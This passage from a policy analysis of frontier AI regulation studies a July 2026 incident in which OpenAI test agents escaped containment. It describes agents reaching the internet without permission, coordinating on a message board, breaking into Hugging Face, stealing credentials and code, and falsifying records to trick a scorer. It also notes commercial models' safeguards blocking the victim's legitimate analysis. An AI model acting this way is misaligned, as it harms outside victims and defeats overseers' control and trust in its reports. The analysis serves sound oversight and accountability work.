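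Legal definitions exclude some incidents. In California, an agent's escape from control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures or kills someone. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls also counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless a test was designed to provoke the behaviour. If an agent broke into a stranger's servers and stole data without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident might therefore not count. New York uses much the same definition. The European code is broader because it names cyberattacks. According to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

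### Harm during internal testing

Suppose a laboratory uses a new model internally for 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and gives the government the full 30 days of access before that release. For the first 60 days, its agents may write code, run experiments and use the company's network before any official has tested them. If one escapes on day 20, the government's test starts 40 days too late. If a thief steals the weights on day 40, withholding the public release no longer keeps the model contained. A model could also sabotage safety research without anyone noticing, so nobody would report it.

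Two existing rules partly cover the period before release. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could expose a developer's poor controls, but a new model's entire period of internal use might fall between two of them. In Europe, a developer has to notify the Commission soon after a model crosses the compute threshold, even if the model has not been released. Most of the AI Act's rules do not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, although signatories of the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life.

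Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI has called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments. It would be better for legal duties to start when a developer first lets a model act as an agent on the developer's own network, rather than at release. The developer could notify a regulator that day, show that it can shut the agents down and keep records for investigators to inspect later. This would not delay research much, and the regulator would know about the model before anything went wrong.

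### Do strict rules spread?

Rules can spread to other countries when governments there copy them, or when companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named the second process the "Brussels effect" because the EU's market is large enough to make foreign companies change their products worldwide.

There is good evidence that governments copy each other's rules, but they tend to weaken them in the process. New York gave up its ban on unreasonably risky releases to match California. By September 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier AI safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a training-compute threshold to decide when safety duties apply, but its largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Similar rules, even mild ones, are convenient for a company that operates everywhere, because one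 set of documents can satisfy several governments. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The evidence for a Brussels effect on frontier AI is weaker. The leading Western developers published safety frameworks before European or Californian law required them, so the frameworks are little evidence of that effect. Better evidence would be a developer adding a safeguard to a model worldwide because the AI Office demanded it, but no such case is publicly known.

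European rules have delayed some products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months later than in the United States and Britain in 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta excluded Europeans from the licence for its Llama models that could process images, blaming regulatory uncertainty. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that Europe's privacy law drove about a third of the apps they studied out of Google's store and halved the number of new apps launched. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues more broadly that European regulation has discouraged investment. But these examples mostly concern privacy law and involve late or missing products, and none shows a frontier developer moving its research to escape a safety rule.

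Moving would not help much anyway. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained, so a company would have to give up European customers to avoid it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have their headquarters in California almost a year after SB 53 took effect. Having to publish a document is probably too small a burden to make a company move, but a much stricter law might.

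The June withdrawal carried a greater risk of driving customers away, because it made American models less reliable than foreign ones. The five senators reported that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so this doesn't show that customers switched. But a hospital that loses its AI system without notice will clearly want a backup that the US government cannot turn off, such as a model with downloadable weights.

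The episode also created a conflict between regulators. On June 1 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, and 11 days later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using the model. As written, the order would have shut out European officials trying to test it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, each government will have to judge the most dangerous models using evidence from its rivals, or wait until the models are on sale.

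## A worked case: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability in July 2026, hundreds of the AI agents taking the test joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the attack, and California has sued over it. The accounts give the times of enough events to check how each restraint performed.

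In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this, to measure the most they could do, and relied on an isolated network to contain them. Some of the tasks were apparently impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

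### From the first warning to the lawsuit

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The date the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC, and the last column counts calendar days from July 11, when an agent first extracted internal data from Hugging Face.

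| Date | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at about this time | 46 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop | 14 before |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down | 6 before |
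| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations | 4 before |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| July 11, 04:38 | An agent extracts internal data from Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, as Hugging Face locks the agents out | 2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
| July 19 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | 8 after |
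| July 20 | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 46 after |
| September 30 | California subpoenas OpenAI | 81 after |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 128 after |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday the 13th. It has not given the hour. By the time of the disclosure, it had also told law enforcement.

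OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI's staff had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried out the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

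### Who could have stopped it in time

OpenAI's time to respond began no later than 00:06 on July 8, when agents in the restarted evaluations reached the internet. They got their first internal data from Hugging Face 76.5 hours later. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation only after 281.5 hours, almost four times as long, and it did so because agents had broken into its own research network, not because of the attack on Hugging Face.

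Hugging Face had less time. Within 26 minutes of the first extraction, live credentials were on the agents' shared message board. After 44 hours, agents were downloading private source code. Hugging Face locked them out after about 58 hours, some 13 hours too late to protect the code. Its security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had put them together, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's findings by the consultancy noze. The attack also fell on a weekend. By noze's daily figures, about 94 percent of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place before Monday.

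The damage was fairly limited. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets connected with the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. It could replace the stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but could not undo the copying of its code.

Of the four steps in a response, OpenAI failed at deciding. Slow detection was not the main problem, since the alarm of June 27 came within a day of the agents' taking over the internal service. Staff traced it to the right evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. They then let the evaluation run, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Stopping it that day would have left two weeks to spare. On July 5 and 6, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why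 it mattered. They fixed the flaws they had found, and the evaluations resumed.

### What OpenAI's own commitments did

OpenAI's safety framework did not prevent the attack, and the testing it calls for created the danger. The company ran ExploitGym to find out what safeguards its models needed. A framework that requires such tests should also specify how securely developers must run them and when staff must stop them. In August OpenAI was still working out which kinds of agent behaviour should trigger an escalation.

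During the attack, no commitment made a visible difference. OpenAI gave up more afterwards, but it did not stop all training and use of the experimental model until July 25, two weeks after the break-in.

OpenAI also adopted a new rule for responding to alarms. Its monitors now aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On July 19 the alarm came at 12:03, so the rule would have required a pause by 13:03. Agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems at 14:43, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Under the new rule, the pause would have come at least an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets, assuming that staff could stop them at once.

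OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made that estimate knowing what to look for. An alarm reached its staff on June 27, and they judged it harmless. The pause rule is probably the more valuable change, because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. It switched to Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against such safeguards. But developers that adopt similar filters should agree on a quick way to exempt verified victims. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access only after the attack.

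### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California's law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack did not cause the kind of harm that triggers the reporting duty, and the law exempts safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

The duty to report may still have applied, because the law also covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Agents falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts that outside investigators examined. They were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they meant to fool people. A lawyer for the state could argue that this still counts as deceiving OpenAI, and that OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking rather than deceit. If the duty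 did apply, OpenAI had until August 4 to tell the state's emergency office. It told the public on July 21, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but neither is necessarily the report that the law requires.

European rules would have required a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported by July 25. OpenAI reportedly notified the EU but apparently hasn't said publicly when. Both deadlines fell well after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

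### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

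Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Hiding the solutions better would have left the agents' main motive in place.

Many agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face acted, so luck may have shortened the attack.

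The two sides limited the investigation to seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, whether there had been similar incidents, and how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and it capped direct quotations from the agents' reasoning at 30. OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

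Gyges objected to METR's work at Anthropic because the company can withdraw the access the evaluators depend on. The same objection applies here, since OpenAI set the dates, supplied all the records and decided whether the team could come back. The investigation's limited scope is an even greater weakness. The alarm of June 27 fell within the agreed dates but outside the agreed questions, so the team could describe the agents' choices in detail without assessing the human choice that let the attack happen. The investigation therefore works well as a study of the agents but not as an audit of OpenAI.

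The investigators acknowledge other limits. They could not question the experimental model. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts, then provided a larger set of 1,196 after the team pointed out gaps. The team estimated that the agents in its final collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But the transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and cannot rule out that it misled them, which is a concern because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

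Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future accidents. This worry affected their judgement calls when drafting and when negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether a report might discourage future invitations.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

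California did have the power to compel answers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The state was not satisfied with what it received. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and instead supplied public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents.

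In a July 28 update to its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed credentials. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can escape its test environment without using anyone's credentials. Still, few readers of the July update would have guessed at 80 losses of control.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegations remain unproven.

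The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants a court order against the practices, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, half the value of the free credits that the outside investigators used. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order controlling how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company.

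Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking, and compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet. Negligence is easier to argue than intent, so a civil case is more natural than a criminal one, though either would come long after the harm.

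### If auditors had been inside OpenAI

A quarterly audit would have missed the attack. Given the average delay of 123 days calculated earlier, auditors would have taken until late September to finish examining a problem that arose on May 26.

A resident team, like the one METR now has at Anthropic, would have had a better chance. The assumption in the earlier example was that such a team would notice a problem within two weeks. Two weeks from May 26 is June 9, a month before the break-in, but two weeks from the June 27 alarm is July 11, the day of the break-in.

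OpenAI's own staff had noticed the problem, so auditors would have needed to do more than notice it. Resident auditors with no stake in finishing the evaluation could have taken a second opinion directly to the board. Their best opportunity was between July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and July 7, when the evaluations restarted. If their contract had required outside approval to restart, the evaluations would have stayed off while the auditors investigated.

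Auditors might have approved the restart anyway. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents found a new way out within a day. But auditors who had read the message board would have known that many agents were working together to get around the rules, and that repairing a few flaws would not stop this. Requiring outside approval after any serious loss of control would add little burden, and it would have been the best chance of preventing this attack.

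### If a treaty had capped training compute

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the experimental model would probably not have existed. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put it far above the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. But the treaty would have had to take effect before the model was trained, because the draft would let people go on using models they had already trained. Willison dates the start of training to June 11, only 30 days before the break-in.

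A looser cap would have changed little. If the United States and China had agreed to freeze training at the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol, the experimental model would have been within the limit or close to it. It was dangerous because OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and then ran it without the usual safeguards. A FLOP count doesn't measure any of these factors. GPT-5.6 Sol agents were only about 5 percent of the participants, but one of them repeated a central step of the break-in after another agent had shown how.

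The milder treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose could even have made such an accident more likely, because it relies on frequent tests for dangerous capabilities, and this attack began during such a test. A treaty of that kind needs a standard for containing models during testing and inspectors to check compliance.

The planned US-Chinese incident channel would not have helped either, since OpenAI had nothing to report until July 20. The channel might have mattered if the agents had been Chinese. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and for a week after the attack ended, nobody could have ruled out that a Chinese model was responsible.

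### A slower attack, or a worse one

One attack is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Suppose that exactly one of 80 losses of control seriously harmed an outsider, and the incidents were independent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would then run from well under 0.1 percent to about 7 percent. At the low end, a developer could expect thousands of incidents before the next serious one, and at the high end about 15. Regulators would need the full list of incidents to narrow that range, which is one reason California's dispute over disclosure matters.

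A worse attack could have finished before any of these restraints took effect. These agents were pursuing a test score and took 44 hours to reach the source code. An attack meant to disable a hospital would not need source code, and live credentials were circulating within 26 minutes. Only an automatic stop could have worked at that speed. The victim also happened to be an AI company, with the staff and computers to analyse thousands of automated actions in hours. A small hospital might have taken weeks to understand what had happened.

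A slower event would give auditors, regulators and courts more time, but only if somebody noticed it. If agents quietly spoiled OpenAI's safety research for six months, there would be no outside victim to raise the alarm. Even in this case, OpenAI had 46 days between the first unauthorised internet access and the break-in, and did not use them well.

The attack is also unusual because it is public. When KQED looked into it in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or may have had failures that stayed inside the company and no law required them to report.
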